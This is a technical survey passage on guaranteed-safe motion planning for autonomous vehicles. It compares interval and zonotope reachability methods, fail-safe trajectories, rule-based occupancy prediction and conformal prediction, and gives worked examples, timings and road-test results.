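The program keeps the intersection with the old interval. No true state is lost, because every true state satisfies the relation.

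Gould and colleagues do not add the gaps between vehicles. For each vehicle they add the sum $s=p+v$ in both directions of the plane. Let $P$, $V$ and $S$ be the half-widths of the intervals for position, velocity and their sum, measured from the undisturbed motion. Without refinement, the position bound moves outwards at the full speed $V$. On the face where the position deviates by $P$, however, the relation limits the velocity deviation to $S-P$, so

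$$\dot P\le S-P .$$

The position interval grows more slowly as it widens. In the straight-line example, this reduces the long-run growth rate of a follower's own bounds from 0.85 to about 0.08 per second. After 3 seconds, the second vehicle's interval is about ±8 cm instead of ±18 cm, which is still nearly twice the true range.

A well-chosen extra variable can also remove an uncertain term from the equations. Yang, Mu and colleagues, in *Guaranteed Safe Path and Trajectory Tracking via Reachability Analysis Using Differential Inequalities*, give the example

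$$\dot x_1=-x_1-r,\qquad \dot x_2=-2x_2+r,$$

where $r$ is a complicated uncertain term. For $z=x_1+x_2$ it cancels, leaving $\dot z=-z-x_2$. The bounds on $z$ therefore stay narrow, and refinement passes some of this precision on to $x_1$ and $x_2$. In three tests with vehicles that track a planned path, this approach gave tighter bounds than a zonotope method and took far less time than the planned motion itself. But the extra variables came from functions that measure the tracking error, and an engineer has to find suitable ones for each vehicle and controller.

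### Choosing the relations

The tightest refinement minimises and maximises each variable subject to all the bounds at once. For $m$ variables, each refinement of a box requires solving $2m$ linear programs, or 144 for a platoon of twelve. Gould and colleagues instead use one relation for each extra variable and ten weighted combinations of each ordered pair of these relations. They prove that adding a variable never loosens such a refinement.

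They compared the two methods on the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system with two state variables. With six extra variables, the linear programs took 23.6 seconds and the sampled relations took 0.027 seconds. The final bound from the sampled relations was about 25 per cent larger. Going from two extra variables to six reduced the size of that bound from 29.4 to 1.7 and hardly changed the computing time.

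Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *linrax*, made the exact method faster with a linear-programming solver that runs inside the same compiled program as the prediction. On a shorter test with the oscillator, it took 2.1 seconds, compared with 38 for a standard solver. They also examined a bicycle-model car whose planned path passes close to an obstacle. The unrefined boxes were too wide to be useful. The refined bounds still overlapped the obstacle, and a simulation confirmed that a disturbance could make the car hit it. The program then adjusted the steering and acceleration commands until the bounds no longer touched the obstacle. This took 195 seconds, which is too slow to do while driving.

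### The verification result and its cost

For the platoon, the unrefined boxes overlapped the obstacle, so they could not rule out a collision. The refined boxes did not overlap it, and neither did the zonotope-based sets from CORA, a Matlab toolbox for reachability analysis. The table gives the time each method needed for a three-second prediction.

| Vehicles | Unrefined boxes | Refined boxes | Zonotopes (CORA) |
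|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.013 s | 0.029 s | 3.1 s |
| 6 | 0.015 s | 1.97 s | 5.6 s |
| 9 | 0.025 s | 10.3 s | 10.6 s |
| 12 | 0.029 s | 35.0 s | 12.9 s |

Refined boxes are about a hundred times faster to compute than zonotopes for three vehicles, but almost three times slower for twelve. With nine or more vehicles, both methods take longer to run than the three seconds of motion they predict. The comparison also depends on the software, since the box method ran as compiled code that can use a graphics processor.

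The computation needed for one refinement grows as $m^2k^2$, where $m$ is the total number of variables and $k$ is the number of extra ones. A platoon of $N$ vehicles has $m=6N$ and $k=2N$, so the computation grows as $N^4$. Doubling the platoon from six to twelve vehicles should multiply the computing time by 16, and the measured factor is 18. CORA's computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of vehicles.

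Much of the refinement's computation looks avoidable. For twelve vehicles, the program uses 24 basic relations and 5,520 combinations of them. Each basic relation links one vehicle's position, velocity and sum in one direction, and no two basic relations share a variable. Combining them therefore adds a multiple of one relation to another. The added relation has a true value of zero, but its interval has some width, so the combination can only widen the result. The 24 basic relations alone would produce the same bounds. Gould and colleagues note that the basic relations are often sufficient.

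The proof covers collisions with the obstacle but not between the vehicles. It assumes that the starting states are known exactly and that each follower measures the vehicle ahead without error. The program also uses Euler steps of 0.01 seconds without bounding their error. At a constant acceleration of 1 m/s², the computed position is off by 1.5 cm after 3 seconds, a third of the deviation the disturbance can cause.

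### What a zonotope keeps

A zonotope consists of a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_1,\dots,g_h$, called generators:

$$\mathcal Z=\Big\{c+\sum_{i=1}^{h}\beta_i\,g_i:\ \beta_i\in[-1,1]\Big\}.$$

For the two cars above, one possible zonotope is

$$\begin{pmatrix}p_1\\p_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\11\end{pmatrix}+\beta_1\begin{pmatrix}0.75\\0.75\end{pmatrix}+\beta_2\begin{pmatrix}0.25\\-0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

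The rear car is still between 0 and 2 m and the front car between 10 and 12 m. But $\beta_1$ shifts both cars by the same amount, so it cancels in the gap. The gap is $10-0.5\beta_2$, or 9.5 to 10.5 m. The zonotope keeps this correlation without an extra variable for the gap.

To apply a matrix to a zonotope, the program multiplies the centre and every generator by that matrix. The result is exact, so a rotation causes no wrapping. To add a disturbance, the program appends the disturbance's generators to the zonotope's list, so the list grows at every step. A platoon of twelve has 24 independent disturbances, so 300 time steps would add 7,200 generators.

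Programs keep the list short by replacing some generators with a box around them. This is where zonotopes lose precision. Boxing both generators in the example gives back the original box and a gap of 8 to 12 m. Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner (2026), in *RAZeR*, measure the loss by comparing the widths after the next matrix $M$ with and without boxing. For a generator $g$ it is

$$\big\|\,|M|\,|g|\,\big\|_1-\|Mg\|_1 .$$

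If $M$ computes the gap, boxing the first generator adds 1.5 m to the gap's half-width, while boxing the second adds nothing. For each generator, their program uses this measure to decide whether to box it or absorb it by lengthening other generators. In almost all of eleven nonlinear test scenarios, this gave tighter results than using one method throughout. It took about 10 per cent more computing time on average.

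*Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (Bjørn, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to save computation, by varying the time step. Far from the unsafe region, a coarse bound is enough, so the program takes large steps. If a set overlaps the unsafe region, the program goes back one step and retries with a smaller step size. Checking a straight boundary requires only the set's extent in one direction, so the program can add up single numbers instead of storing a growing list of generators. The method applies to linear systems with a known matrix.

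### Bounding a thousand plans at a time

A planner that computes bounds while driving has much less time than an engineer who verifies one platoon in advance. Gould, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning*, use the face rule without refinement and look only 0.6 seconds ahead, so the boxes have little time to grow. In the straight-line platoon, the face rule's interval for the second vehicle is about 20 per cent too wide after 0.6 seconds, but four times too wide after 3 seconds.

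In each cycle, their planner randomly draws 1,024 sequences of steering and acceleration commands around the previous best plan. For each sequence, it computes a box at each of 30 time steps of 0.02 seconds. Each box prediction takes about twice as much computation as one simulation, and a graphics processor handles all sequences in parallel. The planner discards every sequence whose boxes leave the track, picks the best of the rest, and applies its first command. It repeats this almost 60 times a second, so it bounds about 60,000 plans per second.

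The vehicle model is a dynamic bicycle model with six state variables: two position coordinates, heading, forward and sideways velocity, and turning rate. Unlike a kinematic model, it includes tyre forces. The tyre formulas fail at low speeds, so the planner switches to a kinematic model there. Bounded disturbances in the sideways velocity and in the rate of change of heading represent model errors.

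Gould, Zhang and colleagues first compared the planner in simulation with a version that simulates each plan once and ignores disturbances. Each version drove 540 three-lap races.

| Outcome | Without bounds | With bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Finished | 44 | 504 |
| Crashed | 141 | 26 |
| Stopped making progress | 355 | 10 |

In 25 of the 26 crashes with bounds, the car had started so close to the edge of the track that the planner never found a safe plan. The version without bounds finished races with only one of the nine settings of its scoring rule, whereas the bounded version finished most races with every setting. The mean lap time over finished races was 5.5 seconds with bounds and 6.0 seconds without them.

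They then tested the bounded planner on a 1/28-scale car, which completed more than 35 consecutive laps without a collision. A separate computer did the planning and sent the commands by radio, and cameras around the track measured the car's state very precisely.

An earlier planner gets its guarantee from the same kind of backward calculation on a grid that Lin and colleagues used for the taxiing aircraft. In a replication of that planner's test, which used a simpler car model with three state variables, the interval planner also avoided all collisions and was 6 per cent slower on average. Computing the grid beforehand took more than 38 hours. For the six-variable model, the computation took more than 115 hours even with a coarser grid, and the car still crashed.

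Even with the interval guarantee, a plan that is safe for 0.6 seconds may lead to a state from which a crash is unavoidable. A full-size car at 20 m/s, for instance, needs 2.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s². The planner has no fallback manoeuvre, and Gould, Zhang and colleagues suspect that this explains the one remaining crash.

The implementation is also less strict than the theorem. To check a box against the track, the program converts only the box's four corners to track coordinates. If the inner edge of a bend has a radius of 0.5 m, it can reach 2.5 mm into a box with 10 cm sides even though all four corners are on the track. The program also uses Euler steps without an error bound. When the speed interval includes the speed at which the model switches, the program uses only the model for the highest speed.

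### The zonotope planner of 2024

The planner of Carrizosa-Rendón and colleagues also uses a dynamic bicycle model with six state variables, but it describes position by the distance along the road and the distance from the road's centre. It rewrites the model in linear parameter-varying form and calculates the matrices from the states in the previous plan. An optimiser then only has to solve a quadratic problem with linear constraints. For 30 steps of 0.05 seconds, this took 0.03 seconds, compared with 8.6 seconds for the original nonlinear problem. These times do not yet include computing the sets.

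The sets in this planner contain all the states that the ego vehicle could choose to reach, except those in which it would break a speed limit, leave the road or come too close to another vehicle. The optimiser looks for a plan inside these sets. A box in the 2026 planner instead contains every state that disturbances could cause while the vehicle follows one fixed plan.

Removing states requires intersecting sets, and the intersection of two zonotopes is generally not a zonotope. Carrizosa-Rendón and colleagues therefore use constrained zonotopes, which add linear equations that the coefficients $\beta_i$ must satisfy. Each step adds generators and equations to the optimisation problem. With steps of 0.05 seconds, planning took 0.02 seconds for three steps, 0.16 for five and 0.91 for seven, and the problem became intractable with eight. The seven-step plan covers only 0.35 seconds, so it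 is out of date before the computation finishes.

Replacing each finished set with the smallest box around it makes the computing time grow roughly linearly. For six steps, planning took 0.21 seconds instead of 0.42. However, the box can add forbidden states to a set of permitted ones, whereas in an interval predictor, enlarging the set of possible disturbed states makes the planner more cautious. Carrizosa-Rendón and colleagues therefore suggest checking the plan against the original sets.

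They tested the planner only in simulation, with parameters from a 1:10 scale car. Their sets do not include a bounded error for the vehicle model, so the results are not a guarantee for a real car. They suggest adding such an error to make the planner robust.

The two planners also make different assumptions about traffic. The 2026 planner knows the track in advance and has no other vehicles to avoid. Its authors suggest handling changing environments in future work. The 2024 planner handles other vehicles, but only automated ones that transmit their positions and planned manoeuvres. It draws a safety region around each one, sized according to the accuracy of the transmitted information. For vehicles that transmit nothing, Carrizosa-Rendón and colleagues say that larger margins are not enough and that a planner must also work out which manoeuvres those vehicles could make.

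## Bounds that assume only physical limits and traffic rules

A planner can also bound the manoeuvres of other vehicles without a model of their drivers. It assumes only that a car's acceleration stays within certain limits and, if the designer wishes, that its driver obeys certain traffic rules. The resulting sets cover every driver who meets these assumptions, including those the linear driver formula does not describe, but they are much larger than sets computed with a driver model.

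### How quickly the sets grow

Suppose the ego vehicle knows a car's position $x_0$ and speed $v_0$ exactly, and the car's acceleration can be anything between −6 and 6 m/s². After $t$ seconds, its position along the road satisfies

$$x_0+v_0t-3t^2\ \le\ x(t)\ \le\ x_0+v_0t+3t^2 .$$

The interval is $6t^2$ metres wide, or 24 m after 2 seconds and 96 m after 4 seconds. The range for the linear driver who accelerates from 20 to 25 m/s with an unknown gain is only 5.7 m after 4 seconds.

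Only stronger assumptions can narrow the 96 m interval, because a car that accelerates at the limit throughout reaches one end and a car that brakes at the limit throughout reaches the other. The formula computes the bounds at time $t$ directly from the initial state, so no error accumulates from step to step.

The interval's growth is a particular problem for stopping. Braking from 30 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 6 seconds and 90 m, and by then the interval for the other car's position is 216 m wide.

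### Intersecting occupancy sets

Koschi and Althoff, in *SPOT*, present an open-source tool from 2017 that narrows these sets with road and traffic rules. It computes three regions for each vehicle and combines them:

$$O(t)=O_1(t)\cap O_2(t)\cap O_3^{\complement}(t).$$

The first region, $O_1$, is based only on the limit $a_{\max}$ on the vehicle's acceleration in any direction. At time $t$, the vehicle's reference point lies in a disc of radius $\tfrac12a_{\max}t^2$ around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. The program encloses the discs for a whole time interval in a polygon and enlarges the polygon by the vehicle's dimensions, so that no collision between two time steps is missed.

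The second region, $O_2$, covers the area the vehicle could occupy if it stays in lanes it may use, does not reverse, does not exceed a maximum speed and can accelerate less at higher speeds because engine power is limited. The program measures distance along the inner edge of every bend, and no real car could take a shorter route.

The third region, $O_3$, is the space around the ego vehicle that other drivers must leave free to keep a safe distance. The program removes this region from the prediction, so it has to underestimate $O_3$ to avoid excluding a legal manoeuvre.

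Every permitted trajectory obeys all the rules, so it lies in the intersection of the sets. The intersection may also contain positions that satisfy each rule separately but that no permitted trajectory reaches, and this excess is conservatism in the strict sense.

Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, add pedestrians, cyclists, turning circles and right of way. Their default acceleration limits are 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, 3.5 m/s² for cyclists and 1 m/s² for pedestrians. They assume vehicles exceed the speed limit by at most 20 per cent. Above 7 m/s, a vehicle's maximum forward acceleration is inversely proportional to its speed.

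The following table gives the possible distance from the starting point, under these defaults, for a car at 20 m/s on a straight road with a speed limit of 80 km/h.

| Time | Acceleration limit only | With engine, speed and reversing limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 24 to 56 m | 24 to 45 m |
| 4 s | 16 to 144 m | 25 to 98 m |

Traffic rules remove 43 per cent of the predicted region's length after 4 seconds. They remove a larger share of its width, because the disc extends 16 m to each side after 2 seconds, while the road may have only two lanes in the car's direction.

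The ego vehicle must also allow for road users it cannot see. Koschi and Althoff place "phantom" vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians wherever a lane or path crosses the edge of the sensors' view, and assume each could be moving at any speed permitted there. At one simulated city intersection with a sensor range of 33 m, the program added 3 phantom vehicles, 2 cyclists and 24 static obstacles.

### When a driver breaks a rule

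In each planning cycle, the program compares the latest measurements with the assumed limits. If a driver exceeds one, the program relaxes only that limit, and only for that driver. For example, a car measured at twice the speed limit gets a new cap of 2.1 times the limit. If a driver crosses into an oncoming lane, the program no longer restricts that car to lanes in its own direction. For a vehicle outside every mapped lane, it drops all the road rules and uses only the acceleration disc.

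The larger set protects the ego vehicle only after the program detects the violation. By then there may be no safe manoeuvre left, because the vehicle's earlier plan relied on others obeying the rule. For example, the prediction excludes overtaking in the oncoming lane by default, because the law forbids it when it endangers oncoming traffic. A driver who overtakes anyway can cause a head-on collision that the original sets did not account for.

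Koschi and Althoff therefore claim legal safety, meaning that the ego vehicle does not cause an accident. To protect against a particular offence, a designer has to drop the corresponding rule in advance, which widens the predicted sets for every road user.

### Short plans that end in a stop

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, combine these predictions with an emergency plan. Any planner, including a neural network, may propose the intended motion based on what other drivers will probably do. The verification program then finds the last point on this motion from which it can guarantee an escape, and computes a fail-safe trajectory starting there. On this trajectory, the vehicle brakes or swerves, avoids all predicted occupancies and ends in a state where it can remain safe indefinitely.

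The vehicle may follow the intended motion only up to that point, and the plan then continues with the fail-safe trajectory. While the vehicle drives, the program tries to verify a new plan. If it succeeds, the new plan replaces the old one; otherwise the vehicle continues with the old plan, including its fail-safe trajectory.

Safety follows by induction. The vehicle starts at a standstill, which counts as a safe state. In every later cycle it has either a newly verified plan or the rest of an earlier one, so its safety never depends on finding a new plan in time. The planner can therefore use an ordinary prediction to plan the intended motion far ahead, while the guaranteed sets only have to cover the short verified part and the escape maneuver.

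The escape does not even have to reach a standstill within the prediction horizon. It is enough to end at a safe distance behind the vehicle ahead. If the ego vehicle has speed $v$, braking deceleration $a$ and reaction time $\delta$, and a leader with speed $v_f$ can brake at $a_f\ge a$, this distance is

$$\Delta=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_f}+v\delta .$$

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The ego vehicle needs 99 m to stop and the leader at least 56 m, so a gap of 43 m is enough. This gap depends only on the leader's rearmost possible position, which stops changing once the leader stands still, so the width of the leader's interval after 6 seconds doesn't matter. With crossing traffic, however, both ends of the interval matter, and a stop that takes a long time still needs a long prediction.

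The argument also depends on several conditions outside the calculation:

- The sensors must detect every obstacle in their field of view.
- Vehicles behind must keep their distance, because the emergency plan ignores them unless the ego vehicle changes lanes.
- The ego vehicle must be able to follow the planned path. Pek and Althoff's planner uses a linear model without disturbances, and they suggest enlarging the obstacles to cover tracking errors.
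- The stopping place has to be safe, which excludes, for example, a level crossing.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving tests with a BMW. In one, they used a planner that chose random speeds and steered the BMW from side to side as it approached a foam car. The fail-safe trajectory took over after 7 seconds and stopped the BMW in front of the foam car. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. Swerving let it wait one time step (0.25 seconds) longer than braking would have.

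These tests stayed below 15 m/s. With the planner's braking limit of 4 m/s², a stop from that speed takes 3.75 seconds, which fits within the 5-second emergency plan. From 30 m/s it would take 7.5 seconds. According to TUM's *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a press release on a 2020 study by Pek, Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff, the system predicts traffic three to six seconds ahead.

### Extreme inputs at an intersection

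For cars on fixed paths, two simulated trajectories per car can replace the occupancy sets. In *Robust Supervisors for Intersection Collision Avoidance in the Presence of Uncontrolled Vehicles*, Ahn, Rizzi and colleagues (2016) use this method in a central controller for an intersection. The controller can override the drivers of some cars, but it can only measure the positions and speeds of the others, with bounded errors.

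Ahn and colleagues assume that each car's motion is order-preserving, meaning that more throttle never leaves a car further back or slower. Drivers who brake to restore a gap violate this property, but the method avoids this by treating the driver's input as any value between two limits instead of a reaction to other cars. The lowest and highest inputs then give the exact lower and upper bounds.

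For each uncontrolled car, the supervisor computes an "idle time" during which it must keep all controlled cars out of the intersection. The idle time begins when the upper bound reaches the entrance and ends when the lower bound reaches the exit.

Suppose an uncontrolled car is 40 m from a 10 m long intersection and travelling at 10 m/s. If its acceleration stays within 2 m/s² and its speed between 5 and 15 m/s, it will enter the intersection after 3.1 seconds at the earliest and leave after 8.75 seconds at the latest. The supervisor therefore has to reserve the intersection for 5.7 seconds, although the car would occupy it for only one second at constant speed. If the car is allowed to stop, the reservation never ends, because the driver might halt inside the intersection.

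Ahn and colleagues prove that a safe control exists exactly when the controlled cars can be scheduled without overlapping one another or an idle time. The supervisor intervenes only when the drivers' present input would make such a schedule impossible, so it restricts them no more than the bounds require.

The exact algorithm may have to try every order of the controlled cars, which means 120 for five cars and 3.6 million for ten. A second algorithm runs in polynomial time but may override drivers unnecessarily, within a known limit. Both algorithms only prevent two cars from being in the intersection at once and don't address rear-end collisions on the approach.

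### What happened in recorded traffic

Koschi and Althoff tested their prediction in March 2019 on four drives along a 17 km route on public roads in and near Munich. A human drove while the prediction ran in the car, taking about 10 milliseconds per cycle for a 2-second horizon. When they later ran the planner on the recordings, it nearly always found a collision-free trajectory, but they do not report how often it failed. In one failure, the map did not show that the ego vehicle had right of way, so the prediction included an oncoming car turning across the ego vehicle's lane.

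On the drive where Pek and Althoff's method intervened most often, the program checked the human driver's motion 6,157 times and could not verify it in 101 cases, or 1.6 per cent. Pek and Althoff examined each of those 101 cases by hand.

| Reason | Cases | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-way rules missing from the map | 33 | False alarm |
| Human driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Justified |
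| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Error in the optimisation software | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | False alarm |
| Pedestrian stepped onto the road | 3 | Justified |

By this count, 54 alarms were false and 47 were justified. The 18 cases of high uncertainty are debatable, since the program was right to be cautious with poor data but the road may have been clear. Counting them as false would raise the number of false alarms to 72.

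The checks are also not independent, since all seven alarms in the mapping category came from a single car that turned into a parking area. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the vehicle by about 30 per cent.

Most of the false alarms came from missing right-of-way information, which let the prediction include illegal turns, so better calculations would have prevented few of them. The low false-alarm rate is limited evidence, however, because the human driver had right of way on most roads along the route and had already chosen which gaps to enter. A planner that has to find those gaps itself may be blocked more often.

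The result may also depend on a low acceleration limit for other vehicles. Pek and Althoff list a limit of 5 m/s² for their experiments, while Koschi and Althoff's default is 8 m/s². The lower limit reduces the radius of the disc after 2 seconds from 16 to 10 m. If the traffic study used the lower limit, its guarantee did not cover a leading vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s².

Koschi and Althoff measured how often road users broke the assumed limits in about 91,000 predictions for motor vehicles, 16,000 for pedestrians and 5,000 for cyclists. They evidently counted the same road user again in each planning cycle.

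| Assumption | Violations | Largest updated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle acceleration up to 8 m/s² | 0.03% | 15.1 m/s² |
| Vehicle speed up to 1.2 times the speed limit | 0.21% | 3.4 times |
| Vehicle stays in permitted lanes | 2.27% | – |
| Pedestrian acceleration up to 1 m/s² | 6.91% | 7.4 m/s² |
| Pedestrian speed up to 2 m/s | 5.83% | 6.8 m/s |
| Cyclist stays in permitted lanes | 31.07% | – |

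They attribute most violations to measurement errors and incomplete maps. This is plausible for the largest vehicle acceleration, which no ordinary car could reach, and for cyclists, because the map often had no lane for them. But the pedestrian limits look too tight, since a person can easily run faster than 2 m/s. In earlier tests on recordings of 1,074 vehicles and 400 pedestrians, every true trajectory stayed inside the prediction.

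### Adding a collision probability

*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps a worst-case test for situations that are clearly safe and estimates a collision probability for the rest. It considers a car that may cut in front of the ego vehicle.

The first stage uses a backward reachable set, computed in advance on a grid of over five million states. The set contains every relative position and speed from which the other car could force a collision no matter how the ego vehicle reacts. A state outside the set is safe, apart from errors due to the grid. Because the calculation assumes the ego vehicle can brake or swerve, the unsafe region is smaller than the one from a forward prediction. However, the guarantee covers only one neighbouring car at a time, so the manoeuvre that avoids one car might lead into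 another.

If the state is inside the set, a neural network predicts the other car's accelerations for the next 2 seconds. The program turns these predictions into probabilities for each cell of a second grid, adds up the probabilities of the cells in which the cars overlap, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a chosen threshold, here 5 per cent. When the network's recent predictions have been poor, the program spreads the probabilities more widely.

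Wang and colleagues trained and tested the network on highD, a collection of drone recordings from German motorways. Its position accuracy 2 seconds ahead was 53 per cent on 100 recorded trajectories of cars staying in their lane and 39 per cent on 100 lane changes. An older method based on Markov chains reached 43 and 27 per cent.

The recordings contain no dangerous events, so the researchers simulated cut-ins to test the collision warnings. In one that ended without a crash, the older method estimated a collision probability above 40 per cent, while their method stayed around 3 per cent and raised no alarm. In another, which ended in a crash, their estimate had risen to almost 20 per cent by 2.6 seconds before the crash. These tests are weak evidence of the false-alarm rate on a real motorway, because the simulated drivers follow simple formulas.

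Althoff and Magdici argue in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants on Arbitrary Road Networks* that probabilistic prediction can estimate the risk of a collision but cannot prove that a manoeuvre is free of one. This objection applies only to the second stage of the Delft method, but that stage handles all the dangerous cases.

### The freezing objection

In dense traffic, the worst case can rule out every useful manoeuvre. Suppose two cars travel at 30 m/s with 55 m of clear road between them, and the ego vehicle wants to merge into the gap. If each car can accelerate or brake at 6 m/s², the space between them that neither can reach is $55-6t^2$ metres long. It shrinks to 31 m after 2 seconds and to 1 m after 3 seconds. A planner using these bounds therefore cannot prove that a 3-second lane change is safe for a 5 m long ego vehicle, although drivers routinely complete such lane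 changes.

In its review of related work, *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024) attributes the freezing robot problem to planners that ignore the ego vehicle's influence on others. Forward reachable sets also make planners overcautious and may leave them with no feasible plan over long horizons.

Fail-safe planning partly answers the objection, because the ego vehicle can begin to merge as long as it can still abandon the attempt. This approach guarantees safety, but the vehicle may never merge if it keeps abandoning its attempts.

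One way to narrow the bounds is to model how vehicles interact. The mildest form of this removes only impossible motions. In *Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles*, Koschi and Althoff account for how other vehicles restrict one another. For example, a car cannot drive through a stationary car ahead of it, so it may be unable to reach the space beyond. This gives up little safety, but it does not assume that other vehicles will yield to the ego vehicle. Koschi and Althoff left this step out of their road tests.

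Assumptions about how drivers respond to the ego vehicle narrow the bounds more. If the rear driver in the merging example does not accelerate once the ego vehicle signals, the free space after 3 seconds is 28 m instead of 1 m, but the guarantee no longer covers a driver who closes the gap on purpose. Game-theoretic planners compute what each driver would choose in response to the others. Prashar notes that these planners rely on simplified models of behaviour, such as perfect rationality, and become too slow with many vehicles.

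Another way to narrow the sets is to learn the limits from data, as Carrizosa-Rendon and colleagues do with each car's recent control actions. The sets are then not guaranteed to cover behaviour that a driver has not yet shown, including in most emergencies.

A planner can also accept a stated risk. Conformal prediction does this for any predictor, including a neural network, without assuming a particular distribution of its errors. The designer runs the predictor on $n$ recorded trajectories that it was not trained on and sorts the errors by size. For a permitted failure rate $\delta$, the safety radius around the next prediction is the error with rank

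$$\lceil(1-\delta)(n+1)\rceil .$$

With 99 trajectories and $\delta=0.05$, the radius is the 95th smallest error. The next error stays within this radius with probability at least 95 per cent. With fewer than 19 trajectories, the required rank exceeds the number of trajectories, and the radius is infinite.

The 95 per cent is an average over all drivers, so the radius could be large enough for every calm driver and too small for every aggressive one, if aggressive drivers make up no more than 5 per cent. Over 200 encounters, the radius would be too small up to ten times on average, but this leads to a collision only if the other car also ends up in the ego vehicle's path.

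The guarantee also requires the new trajectory and the recorded ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Merging can violate this condition if the recordings mostly show cars driving undisturbed, because they then do not represent a driver reacting to the ego vehicle.

Prashar's method detects drivers who behave differently from those in the recordings and enlarges the radius for them. It assumes a bound on how far the error distribution has shifted, and estimates that bound from a model of how strongly the ego vehicle influences others at different distances. Prashar reports greater safety and less caution in simulated traffic. The stated probability holds only if the estimated bound is large enough, so the planner again depends on an assumption about how drivers react.
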